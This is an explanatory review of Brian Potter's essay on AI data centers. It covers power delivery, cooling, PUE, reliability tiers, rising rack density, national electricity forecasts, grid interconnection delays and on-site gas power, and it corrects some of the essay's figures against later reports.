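# Brian Potter's "How to Build an AI Data Center"

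## What is the essay, and how does it say a data center works?

*How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024) is an essay by Brian Potter about the buildings that house AI computers and the electricity those buildings need. A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that holds computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Potter explains how data centers work and argues that in the United States, "available power is fast becoming the binding constraint on data center construction." He means that companies with the money, land and chips for another data center will increasingly be unable to get the electricity.

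Potter has 15 years' experience as a structural engineer, according to the Institute for Progress, where he is a senior infrastructure fellow. He also writes Construction Physics, a newsletter on the technology and economics of construction. He worked for about two and a half years at Katerra, a startup that the investor SoftBank funded to make buildings in factories and that later went bankrupt. He told Jim O'Shaughnessy, in *How to Fix America's Building Problem*, that he joined because he thought the construction industry was backward and inefficient.

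The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that advises federal agencies and briefs Congress. It states on its *Team* page that foundations fund its work and that it takes no money from corporations or foreign governments. Potter's essay is the first part of IFP's three-part series *Compute in America* (2024), which sets out three goals: build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, bring forward new energy technologies to supply it, and develop the security technology to protect what runs on it. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the two later parts, which focus on policy. Potter shares the series' aim and warns early in his essay that losing the lead in AI would weaken American national security. He asserts this in one paragraph, and his account of the engineering doesn't depend on it.

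The newsletter edition of *How to Build an AI Data Center* went out on 10 June 2024, which is also the date on the series page. IFP's own copy is dated 20 June.

### From one computer to a campus

Potter begins with why anyone would want so many computers in one place. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 21 billion petaFLOP. One petaFLOP is 10^15 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. An iPhone 12 performs about 11 trillion of these operations a second, so it would need 2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 1.1 × 10^13, or roughly 1.9 × 10^12 seconds, which is about 60,000 years. Models have grown considerably since then. Based on the figure in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 24 times as many operations as GPT-4.

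Large computers have always needed dedicated rooms. IBM's System/360, released in 1964, came with a 200-page manual on the space, power, temperature and air filtering it required. For decades, these rooms were usually in buildings that had another main purpose. In 2012, the US Energy Information Administration counted 97,000 buildings containing data centers. The data centers were typically about 2,000 square feet and took up 2% of the building on average. Google's first was a 28-square-foot cage with 30 servers, in a space it shared with AltaVista and eBay. By 2024, Google had 37 purpose-built data centers by Potter's count, some of them close to a million square feet.

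The basic unit of a data center is the server, a computer in a flat case that slides into a cabinet called a rack. Manufacturers measure rack height in units of 1.75 inches, and a common rack is 42 units tall, a little over six feet. It holds several dozen servers, along with network switches, power supplies and backup batteries. Dozens or hundreds of racks line each corridor, and the building contains tens of thousands of computers. A campus is several such buildings on one site.

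Power, the rate of energy use, is measured in watts. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt a million and a gigawatt a billion. A server draws a few hundred watts, about a fifth of what a hair dryer does. Thirty 300-watt servers make a 9-kilowatt rack, and a thousand of those racks draw 9 megawatts, not counting cooling. Potter says a large data center in 2024 drew 100 megawatts or more. That is as much as 75,000 homes use, or an electric arc furnace melting 150 tons of steel an hour. He also describes a campus that Amazon bought with 48 megawatts in place and room to expand to 960. Newer plans are larger. Epoch AI compares the power needs of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas to those of Seattle, about 1 gigawatt, and estimates that Microsoft's planned Fairwater data center will need 3.3 gigawatts.

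The industry measures data centers in megawatts because the power supply limits how much computing a site can do. Floor area is a poor measure because two racks that take up the same space can differ tenfold in the power they draw, and racks of AI chips draw the most.

### Electricity in, heat out

A large data center takes its electricity from high-voltage lines and sometimes needs a new substation, a yard of equipment that connects it to the lines. Power typically arrives at 10 to 20 kilovolts, and transformers lower the voltage to between 400 and 600 volts for use indoors, according to the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2011). Switchgear, a bank of breakers and switches, divides the supply among circuits and cuts off any circuit that develops a fault.

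Before current reaches the racks, it passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which stores a small reserve of energy, usually in batteries. If the grid fails, the UPS powers the computers while diesel generators start. The reserve can be small because the generators start quickly. According to the National Academies volume, they take 15 seconds, and the UPS has less than a minute of capacity. The final conversion happens inside the server, where alternating current from the grid becomes the direct current that chips run on. Older computers lost 30 to 40% of the electricity at this step, while modern ones can lose as little as 5%.

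Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. A 100-megawatt data center produces about 100 megawatts of heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove as fast as it is produced. In the arrangement Potter describes, the racks stand on a raised floor, and cool air comes up from below. Two rows of racks face each other across a cold aisle. Each row draws in air at the front and blows it out at the back, into a hot aisle shared with the row behind it. If every row faced the same way, each would take in the exhaust of the row in front of it.

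The hot air goes to a cooling unit, where it transfers its heat to water and then returns to the cold aisle. The water flows to a chiller, a very large refrigerator that moves the heat into another circuit of water outside. In a cooling tower, some of that water evaporates and carries the heat away. Engineers call each circuit a loop, so this system has one loop of air and two of water. Epoch AI describes a common alternative in which fans blow outside air directly over the chiller's coils, which saves the water that a tower would evaporate. Potter also mentions an operator whose chillers cool a million-gallon tank of water at night, when electricity is cheap, so they have less cooling to do the next day.

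Potter writes that removing a kilowatt of heat takes at least about 120 cubic feet of air per minute. For 100 megawatts, or 100,000 kilowatts, that comes to at least about 12 million cubic feet per minute, enough to fill two Olympic swimming pools every second.

Potter doesn't derive the figure of 120 cubic feet of air per minute for each kilowatt, but it is consistent with basic physics. The heat an air stream carries off equals the mass of air passing per second, times the heat capacity of air, times the rise in its temperature. A flow of 120 cubic feet per minute is about 0.068 kilograms per second, and a kilogram of air absorbs about 1,000 joules for each degree Celsius. One kilowatt therefore warms the stream by 1,000 ÷ 68, or roughly 15°C. The figure is a minimum only for equipment that allows a rise of that size. If the air may warm by just 10°C, the servers need nearly 50% more air.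 The total of 12 million cubic feet per minute also assumes that computers draw the whole 100 megawatts. In an average data center they draw about two thirds of the power, which reduces the airflow to about 8 million cubic feet per minute.

### Power usage effectiveness

The share that goes to the computers has a standard measure, power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

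Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. IT power is what the computers draw, and facility power is that plus cooling, conversion losses and everything else on the site. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Potter writes that large data centers averaged around 2.5 in 2007, or 1.5 watts of overhead for each watt of computing. By 2024 the average was a little over 1.5, and the hyperscalers, the technology companies that run very large data centers, did much better, with Google at 1.1 and Meta at 1.09.

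The average PUE is now 1.52, according to the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). Uptime Institute surveys and certifies data centers, and its records go back to 2007. The average dropped from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.98 in 2011 and 1.65 in 2014. After that it barely moved, and in 2019 it was back up at 1.67, so Potter's remark that PUE has "steadily fallen" is not quite right. The early drop came from cheap fixes such as running the rooms warmer and sealing off the hot aisles from the cold ones. Since then, most of the improvement has come from new buildings, while the old ones have stayed open. More than a quarter of the survey's respondents work in a data center over 15 years old.

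An average per facility also gives a modest server hall the same weight as a giant campus. Weighting by size brings the 2026 figure down to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). Google reports 1.09 across its fleet for 2025 in *Driving sustainable innovation for society*. One reason for the gap, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a review on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's site, is control. A company that chooses its own servers and designs its own building can fit each to the other, while a landlord has to cool whatever the tenants bring. (Amazon Web Services, which does well in that comparison, paid for the research.)

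For a builder who is short of electricity, the useful way to read PUE is backwards, as the computing that a fixed supply allows:

| Data centers | PUE | IT power from a 100 MW supply |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 2007 | 2.50 | 40 MW |
| Average, 2026 | 1.52 | 66 MW |
| Average weighted by size, 2026 | 1.36 | 74 MW |
| Google, 2025 | 1.09 | 92 MW |

Google could gain at most another 8 megawatts out of the 100, even with perfect cooling.

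PUE also doesn't measure how efficiently the computers use their electricity. Better power supplies inside the servers save energy, but they reduce IT power, the denominator in PUE, so installing them may make a data center's PUE slightly worse.

### Reliability

Potter says an outage can easily cost an operator tens of thousands of dollars a minute, which is why so much of the equipment in a data center is there as backup. The usual scale for this redundancy has four tiers, which Uptime Institute (2021) defines by what the site can withstand. The last column below comes from an older white paper by Turner, Seader and Brill, *Industry Standard Tier Classifications Define Site Infrastructure Performance*.

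| Tier | Name | What can still stop the computers | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Basic capacity | Maintenance, or a failure in the equipment or wiring | 28.8 hours |
| II | Redundant capacity | Maintenance, a wiring failure, some equipment failures | 22.0 hours |
| III | Concurrently maintainable | An unplanned failure or an operator's mistake | 1.6 hours |
| IV | Fault tolerant | A fire alarm or someone pressing the emergency power-off | 0.4 hours |

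Potter places most large American data centers between Tier III and Tier IV. Part of Tier III's appeal is safety. Matt Stansberry of Uptime Institute told DatacenterDynamics, in *Understanding data center tier classifications*, that staff at Tier III sites don't have to work on live electrical equipment.

Engineers describe spare equipment in terms of N, the number of units the load requires. If a building needs four generators, N+1 means five. 2N means eight, in two complete sets, with the grid connection, the UPS and the rest of the chain duplicated as well. The duplication can run all the way to the server, which then has two power inputs. Turner and colleagues' reason for going that far was their finding that 98% of site failures occurred between the UPS and the computer, where a second UPS helps only if it has its own path to the machine. In the 2026 survey, 44% of operators said 2N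 was their most common arrangement for power equipment, and 40% said N+1.

Potter writes that a Tier IV data center will in theory be up 99.995% of the time, which allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year. That figure is less reliable than its three decimal places suggest. Turner and colleagues meant it as an average over five years with a single outage, and they thought only the best tenth of Tier IV sites would reach it. Their figures are also inconsistent, because they allow up to four hours to recover from that outage, which would average 48 minutes of downtime a year, or 99.991% availability. In 2009 Uptime Institute removed expected downtime from the standard because availability depends so much on how people run a site.

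Potter adds that human error keeps real data centers below the theoretical figure, and recent evidence supports this. Donnellan and colleagues found that 47% of operators had suffered an outage with real effects in the previous three years. Of those, 89% thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

### What the essay leaves out

Potter explains how a finished data center works, but not how to build one, despite his title. He doesn't cover the order in which contractors work, how long a transformer or generator takes to arrive, how many electricians a site needs, or what a gigawatt of capacity costs. The closest he comes to a schedule is quoting an energy consultant, who said a data center takes one to two years to build and at least three to get electricity. His spending figures are company totals, such as the $37 billion Meta planned to spend on infrastructure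 and data centers in 2024, so they can't be used to work out the cost of a single site.

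## What does AI change, in each building and in total electricity use?

Potter is confident that AI makes individual data centers larger and hotter. He is much less sure how it will affect total electricity use, but he expects an outcome between the alarming forecasts and the reassuring ones.

### Heat in one rack

In the early 2000s, a rack might draw 1 kilowatt. By 2024, according to *How to Build an AI Data Center*, a typical rack drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, and a hyperscaler's might draw 20 or more. AI racks draw far more. Most hold graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A rack with 32 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs can draw over 40 kilowatts. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which had just been announced when Potter wrote, holds 72 newer GPUs in one rack and draws 120 kilowatts.

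Nvidia could avoid the heat problem by spreading the chips out, but they would work less well. Chips that share a task exchange data constantly, and short connections cut delay and electrical losses. According to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, designers therefore connect the chips in a rack so tightly that they work as a single computer.

The IEA gives 13 kilowatts for a 2020 Nvidia rack and 130 for the current Blackwell generation, and it expects the Rubin generation to reach 600 by 2027. The tenfold rise from 2020 to Blackwell is probably too large. The 2020 rack held 32 GPUs of about 400 watts each, or 12.8 kilowatts in total, which leaves almost nothing for the processors, networking and storage that the IEA's figure supposedly includes. Counting only the GPUs, the rise is from 12.8 to 72 kilowatts, or 5.6 times, which is still very fast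 for five years.

Potter puts the limit of conventional air cooling at 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. Rear heat exchangers, which are water-cooled radiators on the back of the rack, might raise the limit to 50 by cooling the exhaust air before it reaches the room.

A 120-kilowatt rack shows why air cooling has a limit. Potter gives a minimum of 120 cubic feet of air per minute for each kilowatt, so the rack needs at least 14,400 cubic feet per minute. If the rack is about 0.6 meters wide and 2 meters tall, its front is 1.2 square meters, and the air would have to pass through at about 13 miles per hour even if nothing blocked the opening. Fans also need roughly eight times the power to push twice as much air through the same space. Going from 30 to 120 kilowatts takes four times the air, and so about 64 times the fan power.

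Water can remove the same heat with much less volume, because a liter of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat per degree as a liter of air. A kilogram of water absorbs about 4,186 joules for each degree Celsius it warms. If the water warms by 10°C, the rack needs 120,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10), or about 2.9 kilograms per second. That is roughly 170 liters a minute, about what 20 showers use.

The same sums for other racks give:

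| Rack | Power | Air per minute | Air speed at the front | Water per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2024 | 10 kW | 1,200 cubic feet | 1 mph | 14 liters |
| 32 H100 chips | 40 kW | 4,800 cubic feet | 4 mph | 57 liters |
| GB200 NVL72 | 120 kW | 14,400 cubic feet | 13 mph | 170 liters |
| Nvidia's planned 2027 rack | 600 kW | 72,000 cubic feet | 63 mph | 860 liters |

An operator who wants to keep using air cooling can put fewer computers in each rack or leave more space between racks. Nvidia suggested both for its H100 systems. Both options waste floor space, and Potter cites a design guide that warns of air corridors so large that the computers would occupy only 10% of the floor.

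### The move to liquid

In direct-to-chip cooling, a metal plate with narrow channels sits on each chip. Fluid flows through the channels, picks up heat and carries it to a heat exchanger, which transfers it to the building's water loop. The fluid then returns to the chips. In many designs, fans still cool the parts that have no plate. Immersion cooling instead puts the whole server in a bath of fluid that carries heat but doesn't conduct electricity. The drawback is that technicians have to lift a server out of the bath to repair it.

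Potter wrote that nearly all data centers cooled their computers with air in 2024. He predicted that AI would push new ones toward liquid cooling, first direct-to-chip and perhaps immersion in the long term. The direct-to-chip prediction was fairly safe, since Google's own AI chips and the GB200 NVL72 already used that method.

It has held up for AI. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) modeled American data centers for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, taking the power of Nvidia's servers from manufacturers' specification sheets. They assume that 75% of the most advanced GPUs shipped in 2026 go into servers with four GPUs each, and that the NVL72, which has 18 such servers, becomes the main design. At 120 to 130 kilowatts, a full NVL72 is far above Potter's upper limit for air cooling.

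Systems built as whole racks, like the NVL72, made up only a little over 4% of the servers shipped in 2025, but Smith and colleagues expect that share to reach nearly 17% in 2030. The IEA expects many data centers to keep their traditional design, or to mix ordinary halls with halls for AI. Liquid cooling is becoming standard for the densest AI racks, while a large part of the industry still uses air.

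The power supply inside the building is changing more slowly. Engineers want to raise the voltage from the usual 400 volts to 800 and to distribute direct current, which removes some of the conversions between the grid and the chip. Doubling the voltage also saves copper, because it halves the current needed for the same power. The energy a cable loses as heat depends on the square of the current, so a cable with a quarter of the cross-sectional area loses no more than before. But the IEA expected in April 2026 that new AI buildings would keep using 400-volt alternating current for some time. A key component, a large transformer built from semiconductors, wasn't yet commercially available.

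AI also makes a data center's demand less steady than Potter suggests when he calls it "more or less constant." The chips in a training cluster all compute at the same time, then all pause to exchange data. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes repeated swings of more than half a data center's rated server load within a second. Operators smooth the fastest swings with capacitors, which store and release small amounts of energy very quickly, and the longer ones with batteries. Demand may still look steady from one day to the next, as Potter meant, but the electrical equipment has to handle these shorter swings.

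### Can efficiency keep up with demand?

Skeptics of the alarming forecasts expected better chips and more efficient AI models to limit growth in electricity use, as earlier improvements had. US data centers doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2007, then used about the same amount for ten years, while worldwide internet traffic grew more than twentyfold. Global figures for data centers show a similar pattern. According to a table in *How to Build an AI Data Center*, the world's data centers went from 180 million workloads in 2015 to 800 million in 2022, while their electricity use rose from 200 terawatt-hours (TWh) to between 240 and 340. A workload is roughly one application running on a server, and a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

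Potter has three main replies: operators have already made most of the possible savings on cooling and other overhead, vendors exaggerate how efficient their new chips are, and AI models need so much more computing each year that efficiency can't keep up.

The point about overhead is correct, but AI data centers have little overhead left to cut. For a fixed amount of computing, a data center's electricity use is proportional to its PUE. Lowering PUE from the 2007 average of 2.5 to the best operators' 1.1 saves 56% (1 − 1.1 ÷ 2.5), while lowering it from 1.1 to a perfect 1.0 saves only 9%. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for American facilities with AI equipment in 2024, and 1.136 in 2030. Older buildings could save more, but they don't account for most of the growth.

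Potter's figures don't support his further claim that PUE was the main reason electricity use stayed flat. If workloads rose by 340% and energy by 20 to 70%, then energy per workload fell by 61 to 73% (to between 1.2 ÷ 4.4 and 1.7 ÷ 4.4 of its earlier level). Average PUE barely moved in those years. Even if every data center had gone from the 2014 average of 1.65 to 1.1, that would have cut electricity per workload by only a third. The computers themselves would still have had to use about 42 to 59% less electricity per workload to account for the rest of the fall.

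So much of the efficiency gain came from the computers, through better chips and fuller use of each server. Potter notes that the computing a chip does per unit of electricity doubled about every 18 months from 1970 to 2020. PUE approaching 1.0 doesn't prevent further gains of this kind. The IEA estimates that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by 30 to 40% a year over the past decade, although the gains are slowing.

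Nvidia advertised the GB200 NVL72 as up to 25 times as energy-efficient as its predecessor. Potter expected far less in practice, but didn't give a number. At the rate above, 30 to 40% a year, efficiency improves by a factor of 1.7 to 2 in two years. The measures differ, because the energy an AI model uses per answer also depends on memory, networking and software, but the gap is wide enough to make Potter's suspicion reasonable.

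His best argument is that AI computation grows much faster than chips improve. Internet traffic that multiplies by 20 in ten years grows 35% a year, and chips that improve at about the same rate can roughly cancel out that growth. The computation behind leading AI models was growing four to seven times a year. If chips become 1.3 to 1.4 times as efficient each year, the electricity for the largest training runs still grows about three to five times a year. Better algorithms reduce the computing a model needs to reach a given level of ability, but they don't weaken this argument, because the four-to-seven figure already counts the operations developers perform after using them.

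The argument's weakness is that training is only part of the load. Smith and colleagues assume that training used about 35% of the power drawn by American AI servers in 2024 and will use about 20% in 2030. The rest goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. A forecast of the total therefore also depends on how much people will use AI and for what, which is hard to predict from the growth of training runs.

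Inference has also become much more efficient. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers consume. But people also now use AI to generate video and have agents work through long tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. If the typical task becomes a hundred times larger, it will use more energy even after a tenfold gain in efficiency.

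Cutting the power that idle servers draw would also save electricity, though neither side of Potter's debate considers this. Operators need enough inference servers for the busiest hour, so the servers are idle for much of the day. Smith and colleagues assume average utilization of 20% in 2030, with idle AI servers drawing 20% of their rated power. If a busy server draws its full rated power, idling accounts for 0.16 ÷ 0.36, or 44%, of its electricity. Some experts told them that idle power could be as high as 50% of the rating, because operators keep machines ready to answer without delay, but a hardware architect at a chipmaker supported the 20% figure. Raising both idle power and utilization to 30% adds about a fifth to the electricity forecast for all American data centers in 2030, more than any other single change they tried.

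Growth in computing has so far "more than offset these efficiency gains," according to Smith and colleagues. The decade of flat electricity use is clearly over. American data centers used 14% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, and Smith and colleagues estimate further rises of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. The last two figures rest partly on forecasts of equipment shipments.

### How much electricity, and where

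Early in *How to Build an AI Data Center*, Potter cites a forecast from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, that data centers will use 3 to 4.5% of the world's electricity by 2030, up from 1 to 1.3% in 2022. When he later answers the skeptics, he cites only the 4.5% figure.

| Area and source | Recent use | Forecast | Share of that area's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, SemiAnalysis, in Potter's essay | 1 to 1.3% in 2022 | More than triple by 2030 | 4.5% |
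| World, IEA | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 | About 3% |
| United States, Smith and colleagues | 192 TWh (4.7%) in 2024 | 649 TWh in 2030 | 11.8% |

The IEA's central projection, updated in April 2026, matches the bottom of the SemiAnalysis range. On the same basis, 4.5% would be about 1,400 TWh, which is more than the IEA's most aggressive 2025 scenario, in which data center use tripled from about 415 TWh in 2024 by 2030. The IEA now considers such rapid near-term growth less likely, but thinks demand could be higher after 2030.

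Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers in the United States will use 521 to 843 TWh in 2030, or 9.5 to 15.3% of the country's electricity. In their central case, data centers account for a third of all growth in American electricity use from 2024 to 2030. AI servers alone use 55% of the data centers' electricity, an average of about 41 gigawatts, not counting cooling. Epoch AI estimates that 30 gigawatts would equal about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's.

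A Harvard-led study estimated that 403 American data centers used about 82 TWh in a year, as Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026) reports. This is consistent with the higher estimate of 192 TWh because the study covers only hyperscale sites, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026).

Data centers' electricity use is also spread unevenly, which national averages don't show. Fortune reports that in Oregon, their share of electricity use rose from about 3% to about 23% in a decade, and that they account for 96% of the growth in the state's power sales since 2020. Potter's examples are Ireland, where data centers used almost 18% of electricity, and Virginia, where they accounted for 24% of the main utility's sales.

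Potter also mentioned, as an extreme, projections that data centers might use 20% of all electricity within a few years. None of the newer forecasts comes close to that share worldwide, but BloombergNEF, an established research firm, now forecasts it for the United States, though not until 2035. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that the firm expects demand of 194 gigawatts that year. Seven months earlier it expected 106 gigawatts, and its April 2025 forecast was lower still. Because the forecast has grown by a factor of two and a half in 15 months, it deserves some caution, as it could be too high or too low.

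The world and American forecasts for 2030 are also hard to reconcile. By these estimates, the United States used about 234 of the world's 485 TWh in 2025, or 48%, which is consistent with the IEA's statement that it has about half of the world's data center capacity. But the American forecast of 649 TWh would be 68% of the IEA's world total in 2030. If the American share stays near half, 649 TWh implies about 1,300 TWh worldwide, or roughly 4% of the world's electricity, and the figure Potter borrowed looks much more plausible.

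Part of the gap may arise because Smith and colleagues assume that every AI chip that companies such as Google design for their own use goes to an American site, though some go abroad. The larger difference is in how the forecasts treat shortages. The IEA expects shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections to limit growth. Smith and colleagues start from the servers and chips that analysts expect manufacturers to ship. They don't model a shortage of grid power, so their forecast is too high if there isn't enough electricity to run those chips.

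## Is electricity the main limit on building them?

Potter's central argument in *How to Build an AI Data Center* is that arranging a data center's electricity takes longer (at least three years) than constructing the building (one to two). He says this is because American utilities build few transmission lines, new power plants wait years to connect to the grid, data centers need electricity around the clock, and utilities hesitate to build for customers who may not stay.

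### Why new power takes so long

Transmission lines carry electricity from power plants to the places that use it. The United States added about 4,000 miles of them in 2013 but closer to 500 a year a decade later, according to Fist and Datta in part two of the IFP series. A new line takes ten years on average, much of it spent on permits. The builder needs approval from every jurisdiction and the right to build on every private plot that the line crosses. One proposed line from Kansas to Indiana needs the consent of 1,700 landowners.

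A new power plant also has to go through interconnection, the process of studying, approving and building its connection to the grid. Chris Gillett describes the steps in Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). The grid operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new plant added, looks for equipment that would overload, and sends the developer an estimate for the upgrades. Many developers give up at this point. Those who stay get a second estimate, for the physical connection, then sign an agreement and wait for the utility to do the work. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023.

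Grid operators take requests to connect in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for them, so developers file speculative ones, sometimes for the same project in several places. When a project drops out, the operator may have to redo its studies of the projects behind it, because those studies were based on upgrades that nobody will now build. Mills (2026) reports in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* that about 2,600 gigawatts of generation and storage are waiting, more than twice what the grid already has. But developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. If that rate continues, only about 730 gigawatts will connect.

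Data centers wait in a similar queue. By October 2025 they had requested 143.5 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, where record demand from all customers was 85.9 gigawatts. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the wait is up to seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Potter says a data center needs firm power, meaning electricity available at any hour and in any weather, because it runs day and night. The maximum output of American power plants has grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, but grid operators plan around the output they can count on when demand peaks. PJM, the largest American grid operator, credits a nuclear plant with 95% of its maximum output, coal with 84%, gas with 78%, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. By those ratings, a data center that draws a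 steady 1 gigawatt needs about 1.3 gigawatts of gas plants or 7.7 gigawatts of solar panels. CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole country and found that the capacity operators can count on had not grown since 2010, though this is a rough estimate because other grids use different ratings.

Utilities also have a financial reason to be slow. A substation or power line lasts for decades, and the utility recovers its cost gradually through customers' bills. If a data center closes early, or never uses the power it requested, the other customers have to pay for the equipment.

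Minimum-purchase contracts move that risk to the data center. Potter cites an Ohio utility that proposed charging data centers for at least 90% of the electricity they request, even if they use less. A company that requested 100 megawatts and used 60 would pay for 90. Such contracts also discourage companies from requesting more than they need. In 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a slightly less strict version, with a minimum of 85% for up to 12 years.

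Potter adds that Duke Energy, "which supplies power to Northern Virginia," has introduced similar terms. The main utility there is Dominion Energy, and Duke's customers are mostly in the Carolinas, Florida and the Midwest. The mistake doesn't affect his argument about contracts.

### What Fist and Datta proposed

Potter describes the problem but proposes little policy. Fist and Datta estimate how much power the largest AI projects will need and recommend what the government should do about it. Part two forecasts that staying at the front of AI will require 5-gigawatt clusters within five years. A cluster is a group of chips that work together on one task, and it may span several data centers.

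The forecast starts from training computation, which was growing about fivefold a year. Developers could avoid building bigger clusters by training for longer or keeping the chips busier, but Fist and Datta estimate that together these could cut the size needed by a factor of 11 at most. Fivefold annual growth would cancel out that reduction in 18 months. So far, data centers are keeping pace with the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, going from 1 gigawatt to 5 takes just under two years.

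Since the grid couldn't deliver that much electricity to one place in time, they recommended behind-the-meter power, which a company generates and uses on site without sending it through the public grid. They expected it to come from gas turbines and existing nuclear plants at first, and later from small reactors and geothermal wells.

Part three of the IFP series, from early 2025, proposes "Special Compute Zones," where the federal government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. Fist and Datta argue that companies underinvest in security because whoever spends the most on it falls behind in the AI race, but that faster access to power is valuable enough to make the spending worthwhile. They also wanted the president to use the Defense Production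 Act, which can put orders for turbines and transformers ahead of a manufacturer's other orders.

AI companies also asked for federal help. In 2025 Anthropic projected that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts of power by 2028, and it set out steps the executive branch could take without Congress.

The Biden administration had adopted some of these ideas in January 2025, in an executive order that opened federal land to AI data centers and set some security requirements. Fist and Datta objected that it lacked a full plan for faster permits, asked too little on security, and allowed only clean energy even though gas was the quickest option. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that President Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day in office and promised to fast-track power plants. In July 2025 he replaced Biden's order with one that also offers federal land, directs agencies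 to find exemptions from environmental review, and favors gas, coal and nuclear power. The new order left out the central bargain of the Special Compute Zones, which was faster permits in exchange for stronger security.

Part two also warned that most new AI data center capacity would have to go abroad if trends at the time continued. It projected that worldwide demand from AI could grow by more than 130 gigawatts by 2030, while American generation would grow by only 30. The warning hasn't come true so far. The United States still has about half of the world's data center capacity, and Goldman Sachs expects it to account for more than 60% of the growth in data center power demand from 2025 to 2030, as Mills reports.

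The warning was also less certain than it sounded. Fist and Datta's five estimates of AI's growth ranged from 60% to 330% of the growth in American generation. At the low end, the United States could in principle have supplied every new AI data center in the world. Their conclusion also depended on generation continuing to grow slowly, which they wanted to change.

### Can money buy power sooner?

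CSIS calls electricity the most binding constraint on American computing and reports that hyperscalers can't get enough of it to run the chips they already own. But Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) says supply will "probably" keep up with demand. Electricity costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power.

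According to figures in part three of the IFP series, a data center with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per GPU to build, or $11,250 a year over the GPU's four-year life. Electricity costs about 5% of that yearly amount, or $560. If a developer pays triple for power, the extra cost is about $1,125 a year, or $4,500 over four years. Leaving the GPU idle wastes that much in less than five months, so even very expensive power is worth buying if it gets the chips running five months sooner.

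Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts the cost of delay even higher. He says a 1-gigawatt data center loses about $10 billion in revenue for each quarter it is late, according to *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Huang has an interest in customers building quickly, and lost revenue isn't the same as lost profit. At 1.2 kilowatts per GPU, the IFP figures imply about $2.3 billion a quarter in idle equipment, which is still 20 times the electricity bill.

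xAI acted on this logic in Memphis. The grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts when the data center opened in 2024, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines at the site. The generators it rented cost far more to run than a large power plant, but xAI had its first 140 megawatts of data center running in 122 days.

Other companies are now doing the same on a larger scale. In *US Grid Constraints*, a forecast for SemiAnalysis, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) predict that behind-the-meter (on-site) power will supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028. They found that the shortage of large gas turbines was much easier to get around than many had feared, because other suppliers provided engines and fuel cells. Fist and Datta were right to expect on-site power, although so far it is mostly gas. Solar panels need a lot of land, and today's batteries run down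 after a few hours.

But money doesn't solve every power problem. The Information reported in 2025 that the grid could supply only eight of a possible 20 buildings at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, until new equipment was ready. Generating power from gas on site requires a pipeline permit, and in New Mexico regulators blocked the permit for a pipeline to a large data center that Oracle plans to use. In September 2026 Oracle formally notified the developer that it would delay its payments if the site wasn't ready on time in 2028. Morgan Stanley, which Liu also cites, still expects American data centers to be 33 gigawatts short of power in 2028 after counting the plants that companies build for themselves.

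Burning gas on site also creates pollution that affects other people. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in neighborhoods near xAI's turbines. If companies build and run every gas plant they have announced for American data centers, the added emissions will equal 10% of what the US power sector emitted in 2025, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026).

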